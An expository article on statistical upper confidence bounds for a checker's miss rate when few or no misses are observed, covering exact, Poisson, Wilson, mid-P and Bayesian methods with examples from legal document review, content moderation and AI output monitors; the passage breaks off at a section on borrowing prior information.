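# Bounding the rate of undetected errors from a small number of observed misses

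## What does a count of misses measure?

A checker is anything that examines items one by one and either flags or passes each one. Examples include production-line inspectors, radiation detectors, software test suites and the automated monitors that companies run on the output of AI systems. A checker can flag a good item, which is a false alarm, or pass a bad one, which is a miss. False alarms are fairly easy to count because somebody usually looks at the flagged items. Missed items are passed along with the good ones, so people find them only by checking again or when something goes wrong later. Anyone estimating how often a checker misses bad items therefore tends to have very few observed misses to work with, and often none.

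Statistical methods can turn such a small count into an upper confidence bound, a ceiling on the true rate that comes with a stated reliability. The arithmetic is mostly short, but defining the rate is harder, because the same misses give very different rates depending on what one divides them by.

### Three rates from the same misses

In an invented example, an AI system produces 100,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are bad. A checker flags 2,000 outputs and passes the other 98,000.

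| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | 980 | 20 (the misses) | 1,000 |
| Good | 1,020 (false alarms) | 97,980 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

"Bad" here means bad according to a reference label, the judgement against which someone scores the checker. Assume for now that those labels are right. The 20 misses then give three rates:

| Rate | Divide the 20 misses by | Result |
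| --- | --- | --- |
| Miss rate | the 1,000 bad outputs | 2% |
| False omission rate | the 98,000 passed outputs | about 0.0204% |
| Undetected-error rate | all 100,000 outputs | 0.02% |

The miss rate is the share of bad items that the checker fails to flag. Statisticians also call it the false negative rate, and it equals one minus recall (the share it flags). *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) calls this quantity "missed detection risk" when applied to language model monitors, where it is the probability that the monitor raises no alarm on an unsafe sequence. The false omission rate matters to someone deciding whether to trust a passed item, while the undetected-error rate matters to whoever is responsible for the whole stream.

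A short identity links them. Call the share of all items that are bad, before any checking, the prevalence. Among N items there are prevalence × N bad ones. The checker passes a fraction of these equal to its miss rate, so there are prevalence × miss rate × N misses. It passes share passed × N items altogether. Divide the first number by the second, and N cancels:

false omission rate = prevalence × miss rate / share passed

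In the example, the false omission rate is 0.01 × 0.02 / 0.98, or about 0.000204. The undetected-error rate leaves out the division by the share passed, so it is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. The two rates are close here only because the checker passes 98% of outputs. If it flagged half of all outputs, the false omission rate would be twice the undetected-error rate.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, prove the same identity for a setting where a language model scores answers, people review the lowest-scoring ones, and the rest are released unreviewed. They conclude that once the prevalence and the share reviewed are fixed, recall and the error rate among released answers determine each other, so a developer who reports both is reporting the same finding twice. They also advise against comparing the released-answer error rate across populations with different prevalence, because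 prevalence is a factor in the identity.

### A tiny false omission rate is compatible with a useless checker

Suppose instead that only 20 of the 100,000 outputs are bad, the checker passes all 20, and the 2,000 outputs it flags are all good. The false omission rate is still 20/98,000 and the undetected-error rate is still 0.02%, but the miss rate rises from 2% to 100%.

Lawyers often face a milder version of this. In US litigation, each side must hand over the documents that respond to the other side's requests, and search terms or software pick those documents out of a huge collection. (A responsive document is the "bad item" here, because it is what the checker is meant to flag.) Lawyers call the false omission rate "elusion". According to Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a common error is to read 3% elusion as 97% recall. In their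 counterexample, 100,000 of a million documents are responsive. The review sets aside 900,000 documents as irrelevant, but 5% of those, or 45,000, are responsive. The review has therefore missed 45% of the responsive documents with an elusion rate of only 5%.

Their second example has rarer targets and a realistic sample. About 2% of 500,000 documents, or 10,000, are responsive, and the review sets aside 491,500. Reviewers read 1,500 of those and find 10 responsive documents, an elusion rate of 0.67%. At that rate, the review misses about 3,290 of the 10,000 responsive documents, a miss rate of 33%, with a 95% interval from roughly 17% to 59%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the 10,000 as known when it is an estimate from a sample.

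*Deal Genius v. O2COOL* (2023) involved the same confusion. According to the law firm Sidley, the plaintiff sampled 2,397 of the roughly 660,000 documents it had not produced and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. A further search found 28 more relevant documents. The special master, a court-appointed expert, called the 0.08% possibly "misleading", partly because the sample had contained none of the 28. That reason is weak, because a random sample of that size would include even one of 28 given documents only about one time in ten. His other reason is better. The set of passed documents contained a lot of irrelevant material, which lowers the elusion rate however many relevant documents the search terms missed. Even a rate of 0.08% implies about 530 relevant documents among the 660,000.

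Social media companies publish figures of this kind too. Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, put hate speech at about 0.05% of content views and said that Facebook's systems had found over 97% of the hate speech it removed before anyone reported it. The same month, CBS News' *Whistleblower* quoted an internal study's estimate that the company might act on as little as 3–5% of hate. CBS News also reported another internal estimate, of about 2%.

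All of these can be true at once. The 97% is a share of removed posts, so it gives no information about posts that stayed up, as Rosen pointed out. The 3–5% is a share of all hate speech and implies a miss rate of 95% or more. The 0.05% is a share of views. The last two cannot go directly into the identity, because one counts posts and the other counts views, and a post that stays up but reaches nobody adds nothing to views. Rosen preferred the views measure for roughly this reason, and it is a fair measure of what users see but a poor measure of what the checker catches.

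Meta, Facebook's parent company, still publishes the views figure under the name "prevalence", though it describes what remains after checking and so is closer to an undetected-error rate. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the figure for violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% in late 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta attributed to real-world events. The figure for adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credited to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. By Meta's account, the first rate rose because more bad content arrived and the second fell because the checker improved, but readers couldn't identify either cause from the rates alone.

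### Known misses are usually an undercount

So far we have assumed that the number of misses is known. In practice, a miss is counted only if something else reveals it, such as a complaint, an accident or a second look. Suppose complaints reveal 5 of the 20 misses in the first example. The operator now knows of 985 bad outputs, 5 of which got through, and calculates a miss rate of about 0.5%, which is about a quarter of the true rate.

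People can greatly overestimate how much they have found. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 experiment in which David Blair and M. E. Maron had lawyers and paralegals search the files on a train accident, for 51 topics, until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average they had found 20%. Of the documents they retrieved, 79% were relevant. Grossman and Cormack suspect this is part of the explanation, because searchers who see mostly relevant documents take it as a sign that they have found most of the relevant ones.

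Even careful studies can undercount misses. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the best single AI judge flagged 26 of 87 AI-written clinical notes with verified omissions, a miss rate of 70%. The comparison group of 174 notes counted as clean only because the study's own search had found nothing in them. If some of those notes also lack important facts and the judge passed them, the 70% leaves out those misses. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) gives no miss rate for its AI-text detectors on real applications, because there is no independent record of which applicants used AI. Applicants whose AI use went undetected appear in the data as non-users.

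### Incident counts without a denominator

Public databases of AI failures add a second problem, because a rise in their counts can have several causes. Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that if reported harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more, detection may have improved, or deployment may have doubled. The count alone doesn't show which explanation is correct. Calculating a rate also requires the number of occasions on which the harm could have happened.

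Miles driven are observable in principle, so Santoro thinks self-driving cars largely escape the difficulty. However, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, cautions that companies reporting crashes of automated vehicles don't have to submit how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so a company with more crashes may just have driven many more miles. The crash counts may also be incomplete. For privately owned cars with driver-assistance systems, NHTSA notes that the manufacturer may not hear of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. Medical device reports have both problems. In *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the FDA tells readers not to use its incident reports to evaluate event rates, because incidents are under-reported and nobody records how often people use the devices.

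Even with full records, someone has to choose the denominator. For AI in hospitals, Santoro's options are the outputs the model generates, the clinical decisions it informs, and the patient encounters in which it is active. A single hospital stay can involve hundreds of outputs, so the same harms could look rare per output but common per encounter.

For an output checker, the choice is among the three rates above, and some need data that are harder to get than others. Suppose an operator knows of five misses last month. Server logs record how many outputs there were and how many the checker passed. The number of bad outputs is harder to get because it includes the misses nobody has found. The five known misses give only a lower bound on the month's total misses.

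### The binomial model and the upper confidence bound

To get a ceiling, one has to go looking for misses deliberately and keep track of how many chances there were to find one. (There are several ways to do that, from re-reading passed items to planting known errors.) The standard model for the result is the binomial distribution. Lu (2020), in *Estimating Instrument Performance*, sets it out for tests of detection instruments. Run n tests. Each either succeeds or fails, each has the same probability of failure p, and no result affects another. The probability of exactly k failures is then

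P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The last two factors give the chance of one particular sequence with k failures, and the bracket is the number of such sequences.

Suppose testers draw 100 bad outputs at random and run them through the checker, whose true miss rate is 2%. They should expect two misses, but they will see exactly two only about 27% of the time. They will see one about equally often, three about 18% of the time, and none about 13%.

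A team that sees no misses in 100 tests cannot conclude that the miss rate is zero, because a checker with a 2% miss rate would produce the same result fairly often. A checker with a 5% miss rate would produce it only about 6 times in 1,000. If we reject every miss rate that would give no misses less than 5% of the time, the highest remaining rate is just under 3%, which is the 95% upper confidence bound.

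The 95% describes the procedure. Lu explains that if people repeated the same experiment many times and computed the limits each time, at least the stated share of those limits would contain the true rate. Suppose the true miss rate is 4%, and many teams each test 100 bad outputs. About 17 teams in 1,000 will see no misses and report a bound just under 3%, which is wrong, though they can't tell this from their own data. The rest will see at least one miss and report a bound above 4%.

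A 95% upper bound of 3% does not mean there is a 95% probability that the miss rate is below 3%. The rate is a fixed number, and assigning a probability to where it lies requires some prior view of which rates were plausible before the test. The bound is also not an estimate of the rate, which may be far below 3%, and a test with no misses cannot show how far. The bound depends on the model's assumptions, which do not hold if outputs tend to fail together or if the tests are easier than real use.

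Legal reviewers treat a sample with no misses as a pass. The e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012) describes a test in which the reviewer picks the highest acceptable elusion rate, calculates the required sample size, and accepts the review if the sample contains no responsive documents. Passing supports the claim that elusion is no higher than the chosen rate, at the stated confidence, but some responsive documents may still remain.

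A clean sample also supports a claim only about elusion (the false omission rate). If reviewers read a random 3,000 of the 98,000 passed outputs in the first example, they will find none of the 20 misses about 54% of the time. Their upper bound on elusion is then just under 0.1%, which allows about 98 misses among all the passed outputs. Since the checker caught 980 bad outputs, 98 misses would mean a miss rate of about 9%. If it had caught only two, the same clean sample would be compatible with a miss rate of 98%.

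## How do zero, one or a few misses become an upper bound?

The reasoning that gave an upper bound of just under 3% for 100 tests with no misses works for any number of misses. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which the observed number of misses or fewer would occur exactly 5% of the time. C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published this method in 1934, and statisticians call the results Clopper–Pearson limits, or "exact" limits because the calculation uses the binomial distribution rather than an approximation.

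### Zero misses and the rule of three

Suppose testers put n known bad items through a checker and it flags every one. If the true miss rate is p, each item had a probability of 1 − p of being flagged, so the probability of no misses was (1 − p)^n. Set that equal to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 100 items the bound is 2.95%, and with 300 it is 0.99%.

Taking logarithms of the first line gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n. This shortcut is called the rule of three. It is slightly conservative, giving 3% for 100 items instead of the exact 2.95%. The 3 comes from choosing 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the constant is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, which Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, rounds up to 5 for a "Rule of Five".

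Doctors know the rule largely through "If nothing goes wrong, is everything alright?", a 1983 paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Its readers needed to know how common a serious side effect could be when no patient in a drug trial had suffered one. The rule spread slowly outside medicine. In 2006 Rivest, a computer scientist who wanted to know how many precincts to recount after an election, still thought it was perhaps not very well known.

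The bound depends on how many items people tested, and hardly at all on what percentage of the total that was. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, describes a customer who wanted a bound on how often aircraft would fail a ten-year corrosion inspection. Every aircraft inspected so far had passed, but the customer would say only that this was 2.5% of the fleet. In a fleet of 200, that is five aircraft, and five passes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. (The rule of three would give 60%, so it is a poor approximation for very small samples.)

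When there are zero misses, some people instead pretend that the next test would have been a miss and report 1/(n + 1). Scholz finds this reasonable as a cautious estimate, but as an upper bound it has a confidence of only about 63%. A 95% upper bound is three times as large.

### One or more misses

Now suppose the checker misses 3 of 300 known bad items. The natural estimate of the miss rate is 3/300, or 1%. To get the bound, try higher and higher miss rates and calculate how often each would give three misses or fewer:

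| Candidate miss rate | Probability of 3 or fewer misses in 300 |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 65% |
| 2% | 15% |
| 2.5% | 5.7% |
| 2.56% | 5.0% |
| 3% | 2.0% |

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 2.6%. In general, with k misses in n tests, the bound is the value of p that solves

P(0) + P(1) + … + P(k) = 0.05

where P(i) is the binomial probability of exactly i misses.

The upper bound for k misses in n tests can be computed directly as the 95th percentile of the Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. For 3 misses in 300, the parameters are 4 and 297. Each test can be treated as drawing a random number uniformly between 0 and 1, with a miss whenever the number falls below the miss rate p. More than k misses occur exactly when the (k + 1)th smallest of the n numbers falls below p, and that number follows this Beta distribution. The bound is the value of p at which the probability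 of more than k misses is 95%, so it is the distribution's 95th percentile. The formula is BETAINV(0.95, k+1, n−k) in a spreadsheet and qbeta(0.95, k+1, n−k) in R. If the checker misses every item, the bound is 100%.

An upper bound on the miss rate also gives an upper bound on anything that rises with the miss rate. Scholz applies this to the Space Shuttle, whose boosters were held to the launch pad by eight studs. In 114 launches, 25 of the 912 studs had failed to drop away cleanly, which gives an estimated failure rate of 2.7% with an upper bound of 3.8%. The chance that four or more studs fail this way in one launch rises with the rate for a single stud, so putting 3.8% into the binomial formula gives an upper bound of about 0.013% on that chance.

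The same goes for the undetected-error rate (prevalence times miss rate). If the prevalence is known to be 1%, then 3 misses in 300 mean an undetected-error rate of at most 1% × 2.56%, or about 0.026%. If the prevalence also comes from a sample, a simple safe method is to calculate a 97.5% upper bound for each and multiply them. Each bound fails at most 2.5% of the time, so both hold at least 95% of the time.

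### Limits on the expected count

When misses are rare, the number of tests nearly drops out of the problem. What matters is the expected number of misses, n × p, usually written λ. The count of misses then follows the Poisson distribution very closely:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Scholz points out that the quality of this approximation depends on how small p is, and hardly at all on n.

F. Garwood published upper and lower limits for λ in 1936. According to Zieliński (2021), in *The shortest confidence interval for Poisson mean*, Garwood based them on Clopper and Pearson's construction. The upper limit is again the value of λ at which the probability of k or fewer misses is 5%. For k = 0, e^(−λ) = 0.05, so λ is 2.996, which the rule of three rounds to 3. For larger counts, the limit can be found by treating misses as points scattered at random along a line, with an average of one per unit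 of length. A stretch of length λ contains k or fewer misses exactly when the (k + 1)th miss lies beyond its end. The distance to that miss has the same distribution as half a chi-square variable with 2(k + 1) degrees of freedom, so the limit is half the 95th percentile of that chi-square distribution. With three misses, there are 8 degrees of freedom, the percentile is 15.51, and the limit is 7.75.

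To turn a limit into a bound on the miss rate, divide it by the number of tests:

| Misses | One-sided 95% limit on the expected count | Bound on the miss rate for 300 tests | Upper end of the two-sided 95% interval for the count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.00% | 3.69 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 1.58% | 5.57 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 2.10% | 7.22 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 2.58% | 8.77 |
| 5 | 10.51 | 3.50% | 11.67 |

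For 3 misses in 300, the Poisson bound is 2.58% and the exact binomial one is 2.56%. The table also shows what a miss costs. A team that planned 300 tests to show a miss rate below 1%, and then saw one miss, would have needed about 474 tests with only that one miss to make the same claim. (It can't simply add the extra tests afterwards, because a decision to continue that depends on the results changes the calculation.)

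With few events, the bound lies far above the estimate. Scholz applies the Poisson limits to Boeing's figures on jet airliners destroyed in accidents up to 2001. Concorde had lost one aircraft in roughly 83,000 departures, so the estimate was 12 per million and the upper bound was 57 per million, nearly five times as high. The Boeing 747-400 had lost three, and its bound of 2.69 per million was about two and a half times the estimate of 1.04. The Boeing 707 and 720 had lost 121 between them, and their bound of 10.29 per million was only 16% above the estimate of 8.85.

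Testers often don't choose the number of bad items. If they label a random 10,000 outputs and find 287 bad ones, another sample might have contained 310. The same problem arises in particle physics, where the number of background events varies from one run to the next (Ranucci, 2009, *Binomial and ratio-of-Poisson-means frequentist confidence intervals applied to the error evaluation*). The exact limits stay valid because the bound fails at most 5% of the time for each possible number of bad items, and therefore at most 5% of the time on average over all of them. The testers can use 287 as if they had fixed it in advance, as long as the misses did not influence how many items they tested.

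### One-sided and two-sided limits

Many programs report a two-sided 95% interval by default. The usual construction allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper limit is a 97.5% upper bound, which is higher than the one-sided 95% bound. For 3 misses in 300, the upper limit is about 2.9% instead of 2.6%.

A one-sided upper bound is enough for someone who only wants to know how bad a checker could be. With no misses, the lower limit is zero anyway. Scholz calculates that in this case, using the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval instead of a one-sided 95% bound takes 23% more tests to reach the same upper limit, all without a miss. Software that gives only two-sided intervals can still produce the one-sided 95% bound, which is the upper end of a 90% interval.

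The 5% can also be divided unequally between the two ends to make the interval as short as possible. Zieliński proves that for zero or one event, the shortest Poisson interval puts all 5% at the upper end, which gives the one-sided bound. For larger counts, the best split changes with the count. Zieliński recommends these shortest intervals, especially for small counts, but choosing the split after seeing the count weakens the guarantee. For example, if the true expected count is exactly 3, the published limits exclude it whenever the observed count is 0 or at least 9. That happens about 5.4% of the time, so the coverage is 94.6% instead of 95%. A one-sided bound chosen in advance avoids this small shortfall.

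### When the items are a finite batch

So far p has been a property of the checker, and the tests a sample of what it might do. Sometimes the question is about one particular batch, such as last month's passed outputs. Sampling without replacement then helps, because every item that reviewers examine is one less to be uncertain about. The binomial distribution gives way to the hypergeometric. In a batch of N items containing D bad ones, the probability of finding exactly x bad items in a random sample of n is

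P(x) = C(D, x) × C(N − D, n − x) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The upper bound is the largest D that would give so few bad items more than 5% of the time.

Rivest works through an election with 400 precincts, where the announced winner led by 1% of the vote. If nobody would dare to alter more than 20% of the votes in a precinct, changing the result would have required tampering with at least 10 precincts. The rule of three gives a sample of 3 × 400/10 = 120 precincts to recount. Sampling without replacement requires only 103, because 120 draws with replacement would pick some precincts twice and cover only about 104 different ones. From this Rivest gets a formula, N × (1 − e^(−3/b)), for the sample size needed to find at least one of b bad items among N. In a check of every case up to 5,000 items, the formula was at most 4 too high or 1 too low.

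A fixed percentage is a bad substitute for this calculation. If officials recounted 1% of those 400 precincts, they would check four and have only about a 10% chance of finding at least one of the 10 bad ones.

The difference between the two distributions is small when the sample is a small part of the batch and grows as the sample does. For a batch of 400 items in which reviewers find nothing bad, the bounds are:

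| Items examined | Bound on bad items in the batch (hypergeometric) | Binomial bound × 400 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 103 | 9 | 11.5 |
| 200 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 300 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 400 | 0 | 3.0 |

Once reviewers have examined everything, the hypergeometric bound equals the number of bad items they found, here zero, assuming they recognise a bad item when they see one. The binomial figure stays at 3 because it comes from a bound on the checker's underlying miss rate. If a checker flagged all 400 bad items in a batch, it missed none of them, but a miss rate of 0.75% is still possible for the next 400. So the hypergeometric bound suits a decision about releasing a particular batch, while a claim about how well the checker will work in future needs the binomial one.

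A very small sample gives a loose bound even when the batch is finite. Scholz discusses a plan to test 12 of 200 rocket motors, in which all 12 were expected to pass. If they did, the upper bound would still be 42 defective motors among the 200.

### Why the normal approximation fails

Introductory textbooks usually teach a different formula. It takes the observed share of misses, p̂ = k/n, and adds a multiple of its estimated standard error:

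upper bound = p̂ + 1.645 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 3 misses in 300, the normal approximation, or Wald interval, gives an upper bound of 1.94%, well below the exact 2.56%. A checker with a true miss rate of 1.94% would produce three misses or fewer about one time in six, so the data are far from ruling out higher rates.

With no misses, the formula gives an upper bound of zero, however few items were tested. It uses the number of observed misses to estimate both the rate and its uncertainty, so when a sample happens to contain too few misses, the estimate and the margin of error are both too small. Scholz shows that the minimum coverage of this "95%" bound is zero. As the true rate approaches zero, almost every sample contains no misses, so the bound is almost always zero, which is below the true rate.

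This happens even with samples that look large. McGrath and Burke (2023), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, calculate that for a true rate of 1 in 1,000 and a sample of 600, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only 45% of the time. The other 55% of samples contain no events, and each of those yields an interval from zero to zero.

Bai and Lam (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, simulated several methods for an event with a probability of one in a million. They had in mind problems such as the safety of self-driving cars, where failures are rare and nobody knows in advance how rare. Their table gives the share of nominal 95% two-sided intervals that contained the true probability:

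| Expected number of events | Normal | Wilson | Exact | Chernoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 87.0% | 96.3% | 98.0% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 92.6% | 96.3% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| 30 | 93.1% | 94.5% | 95.5% | 99.6% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 94.6% | 95.5% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 94.5% | 94.9% | 95.5% | 99.6% |

The normal interval is least reliable when events are fewest, and when it misses the true value it is nearly always too low, which is the dangerous direction. When the expected count is 5, the interval lies entirely below the true value about 12.5% of the time and entirely above it only about 0.5% of the time. *Better Estimates of Confidence Intervals for Very Low Error Rate Population*, published in *Management Science*, also warns that the normal assumption sets both limits too low and makes people too optimistic.

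A common rule of thumb is that the normal formula can be used once the sample contains enough events, say 30. Bai and Lam point out that this is circular, because inferring from 30 observed events that the expected number is near 30 already relies on the same kind of approximation. In their simulations, the rule worked reasonably well when sampling continued until the 30th event, but that result doesn't help when only three events have been observed.

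### Wilson, mid-P and the price of a guarantee

The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927, is a better approximation. It also uses the normal distribution, but it calculates the standard error from each candidate rate p instead of from p̂. The limits are the solutions of

(p̂ − p)² = z² × p(1 − p)/n

with z = 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound. With no misses, this gives z²/(n + z²), or about 2.7/n, which is close to the rule of three. (Readers who take the formula from Lu should be careful. The version printed there squares a term under the root that should not be squared, and for 2 events in 20 trials it gives 4% to 28%, where the correct 95% interval is about 3% to 30%.)

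The mid-P method starts from the exact calculation but counts only half the probability of the observed number of misses. The bound is the p that solves

P(fewer than k misses) + ½ × P(exactly k misses) = 0.05

With no misses, this becomes (1 − p)^n = 0.10, so the bound is about 2.3/n. That is the same as the exact bound at 90% confidence.

Chernoff's inequality gives a cruder limit on the probability of a low count, and Bai and Lam use it to derive an interval with a simple formula. The interval is always valid but very wide. They use it to study the other methods mathematically and advise against using it in practice.

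The table below compares the one-sided 95% bounds for 300 tests. The last column gives the lowest coverage each method can have when misses are rare.

| Method | No misses | 3 misses | Lowest coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 0% | 1.94% | 0% |
| Mid-P | 0.76% | 2.37% | 90% |
| Wilson | 0.89% | 2.48% | 93.3% |
| Exact | 0.99% | 2.56% | 95% |
| Chernoff | 2.00% | 3.73% | about 99% |

Critics of the exact bound say it is too cautious. Its coverage is 95% only at certain true rates and higher at all others. If the true rate is below about 3/n, the bound can't fail, because even a sample with no misses gives a bound of about 3/n. Averaged over many possible rates, a "95%" exact bound is right noticeably more than 95% of the time, so its users need larger samples or must make weaker claims. For this reason Alan Agresti and Brent Coull argued in 1998 that approximate intervals are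 better than exact ones, and recommended Wilson's. McGrath and Burke list several other reviewers who favour Wilson or mid-P, though one of them, Stein Vollset, considered the exact interval safe to use as well.

Scholz doesn't consider good average coverage enough when bounding a risk, and compares it to a statistician with "his head in the oven and his feet in an ice bucket" who feels fine on average. A checker has one true miss rate, and its owner doesn't know whether the approximate method falls short at that rate. For rare misses, the shortfall is greatest when the true rate is just above the bound computed from a sample with no misses. A 95% mid-P bound then falls below the true rate 10% of the time, and a Wilson bound does so 6.7% of the time.

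The exact bound's caution comes from the guarantee itself, so a better formula can't remove it. No guaranteed upper bound can be smaller than the exact one, provided that the bound never falls when the number of misses rises. Suppose some method gave a smaller upper bound than the exact method after k misses, and take a true rate between the two figures. At that rate, k or fewer misses happen more than 5% of the time, and the method's bound is too low every time they do, which breaks the 95% guarantee. For two-sided intervals, Ranucci describes two methods that usually give shorter intervals than Clopper–Pearson and still never fall below the stated coverage. They work by moving the allowed error between the two ends, which a one-sided bound can't do because it has only one end.

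To establish a given upper bound on the miss rate when no misses are observed, the exact method needs about 11% more tests than Wilson and 30% more than mid-P. McGrath and Burke found a larger difference for two-sided intervals. When they planned samples for a margin of error of 40% of the true rate, the exact method needed about 40% more items than Wilson or the normal formula, for example 3,300 instead of 2,400 or 2,500 for a rate of 1%. That comparison seems unfair to the exact method. If the margin means half the width of the interval, Zieliński's table of exact Poisson limits suggests that about 27 expected events are enough, around 12% more than the 24 needed with the normal formula. The 33 or 34 events that McGrath and Burke require fit a margin measured from the estimate to the upper limit, which is the longer side of the interval. Wilson would need about as many if its margin were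 measured the same way.

Bai and Lam recommend the exact interval to anyone who needs the stated confidence guaranteed, and Wilson's otherwise. That seems right. A team that tracks hundreds of checkers and wants its bounds to be right 95% of the time overall loses little by using Wilson's. For a single claim about a checker's maximum miss rate, the exact bound is the better default. With 3 misses in 300, it is less than a tenth of a percentage point higher than Wilson's.

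## What does prior knowledge add to a small count?

If a checker misses nothing in 300 tests, the exact upper bound on its miss rate is 0.99%, whether it is an untried prototype or the tenth version of a checker with a long record. Bayesian methods take that record into account. They also give the probability that this particular checker's miss rate is below a given value, which a confidence bound cannot provide.

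Suppose a team believes before testing that the miss rate is either 0.1% or 1%, with equal probability. The checker then flags all 300 known bad items. A checker with a 0.1% miss rate would do that 74% of the time, and one with a 1% miss rate only 4.9% of the time. Multiplying each figure by its starting probability of one half, then rescaling the results to add up to one, raises the probability of the lower rate to 94%. Statisticians call the starting probabilities the prior and the updated ones the posterior.

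### The Beta-binomial update

A real miss rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the prior has to be a curve. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, whose height at the rate p is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1). The probability of k misses in n tests is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). Multiplying the two adds the exponents:

p^(a + k − 1) × (1 − p)^(b + n − k − 1)

With a Beta(a, b) prior, the posterior is also a Beta distribution, with parameters a + k and b + n − k, where k is the number of misses and n − k is the number of catches. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, interpret the prior as equivalent to having already seen a events in a + b trials.

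The uniform prior, with a = b = 1, makes every miss rate equally likely. After 3 misses in 300 tests, the posterior has parameters 4 and 298, and its 95th percentile, the 95% credible bound, is 2.56%. Anyone who accepts the prior and the binomial model can say that the miss rate is below 2.56% with 95% probability. The exact bound is also 2.56%, but it doesn't support that statement.

The calculation is fast enough to repeat for every question in a benchmark. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), combining the Beta posteriors for 100 prompts takes under a second. The posteriors also correct impressions left by a single run. In one test, an AI agent failed four tasks, two of which it solves in at least 10 of 15 attempts.

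The simplest use of the update is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century. Under a uniform prior, the probability that the checker misses the next bad item is the mean of the posterior:

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

After no misses in 300 tests, Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability of a miss on the next test at 1/302, or 0.33%. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) shows that after a single miss in n tests the probability is 2/(n + 2), so a first miss roughly doubles the estimate. Laplace applied the rule to 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day. He added that the odds were far higher for anyone who understood what causes sunrises. The rule suits someone who knows only the count, and most people testing a checker know more than that.

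### Default priors disagree when misses are few

Statisticians have proposed several priors for people who want to add as little information as possible. Besides the uniform prior, the best known is the Jeffreys prior, with a = b = ½, which Harold Jeffreys designed to give consistent answers whichever scale one uses for the rate. The table gives 95% upper bounds for 300 tests:

| Prior | a and b | No misses | 3 misses |
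| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haldane | 0 and 0 | no valid posterior | 2.09% |
| Jeffreys | ½ and ½ | 0.64% | 2.33% |
| Uniform | 1 and 1 | 0.99% | 2.56% |
| "Agresti" (Lu's name) | 2 and 2 | 1.56% | 3.00% |
| Exact bound, no prior | – | 0.99% | 2.56% |

With no misses, the Jeffreys bound is about a third lower than the uniform one. With 3 misses it is 9% lower, and with 30 misses in 3,000 tests the two are nearly equal (1.33% and 1.35%). The Jeffreys prior rises steeply near 0% and 100%, so it gives miss rates below 1% a 6.4% probability, compared with 1% under the uniform prior. A test with no misses rules out the high rates but leaves the extra weight near zero, which lowers the bound.

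Winkler and colleagues show that setting a and b equal and shrinking them can bring the bound after a clean test arbitrarily close to zero. They conclude that these priors can't be called objective when there are no events. They also point out that all the symmetric ones put half their probability on rates above 50%, which hardly anyone would believe of a real product. Lu ranks the uniform prior first and Jeffreys last for testing detectors, but regards all such defaults as a last resort.

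The uniform prior gives almost the same answer as the exact bound, and there is a neat reason. *Probability and Measurement Uncertainty in Physics* derives the 95% limit after no events as

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1))

which is the exact bound for n + 1 tests. To see where the extra test comes from, treat each test once more as a random number that gives a miss when it falls below the miss rate. A uniform prior makes the miss rate itself one more such number. If there were no misses in 300 tests, the miss rate is the smallest of 301 random numbers, and the chance that the smallest of 301 exceeds p is (1 − p)^301. With some misses the result is similar: the uniform-prior bound for k misses in n tests is the exact bound for k misses in n + 1.

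Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) report in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that, among the common default priors, only the uniform prior and one due to Arnold Zellner agree with the rule of three. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, describe the exact interval as the Bayesian one with the uniform prior removed. For an upper bound that is half right, because the exact formula corresponds to a = 1 and b = 0, which removes the uniform prior's imaginary catch but not its imaginary miss.

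### Borrowing from an earlier version

A default prior therefore changes little except how the result is interpreted. The obvious source of real prior information is an earlier version of the checker or a similar checker.

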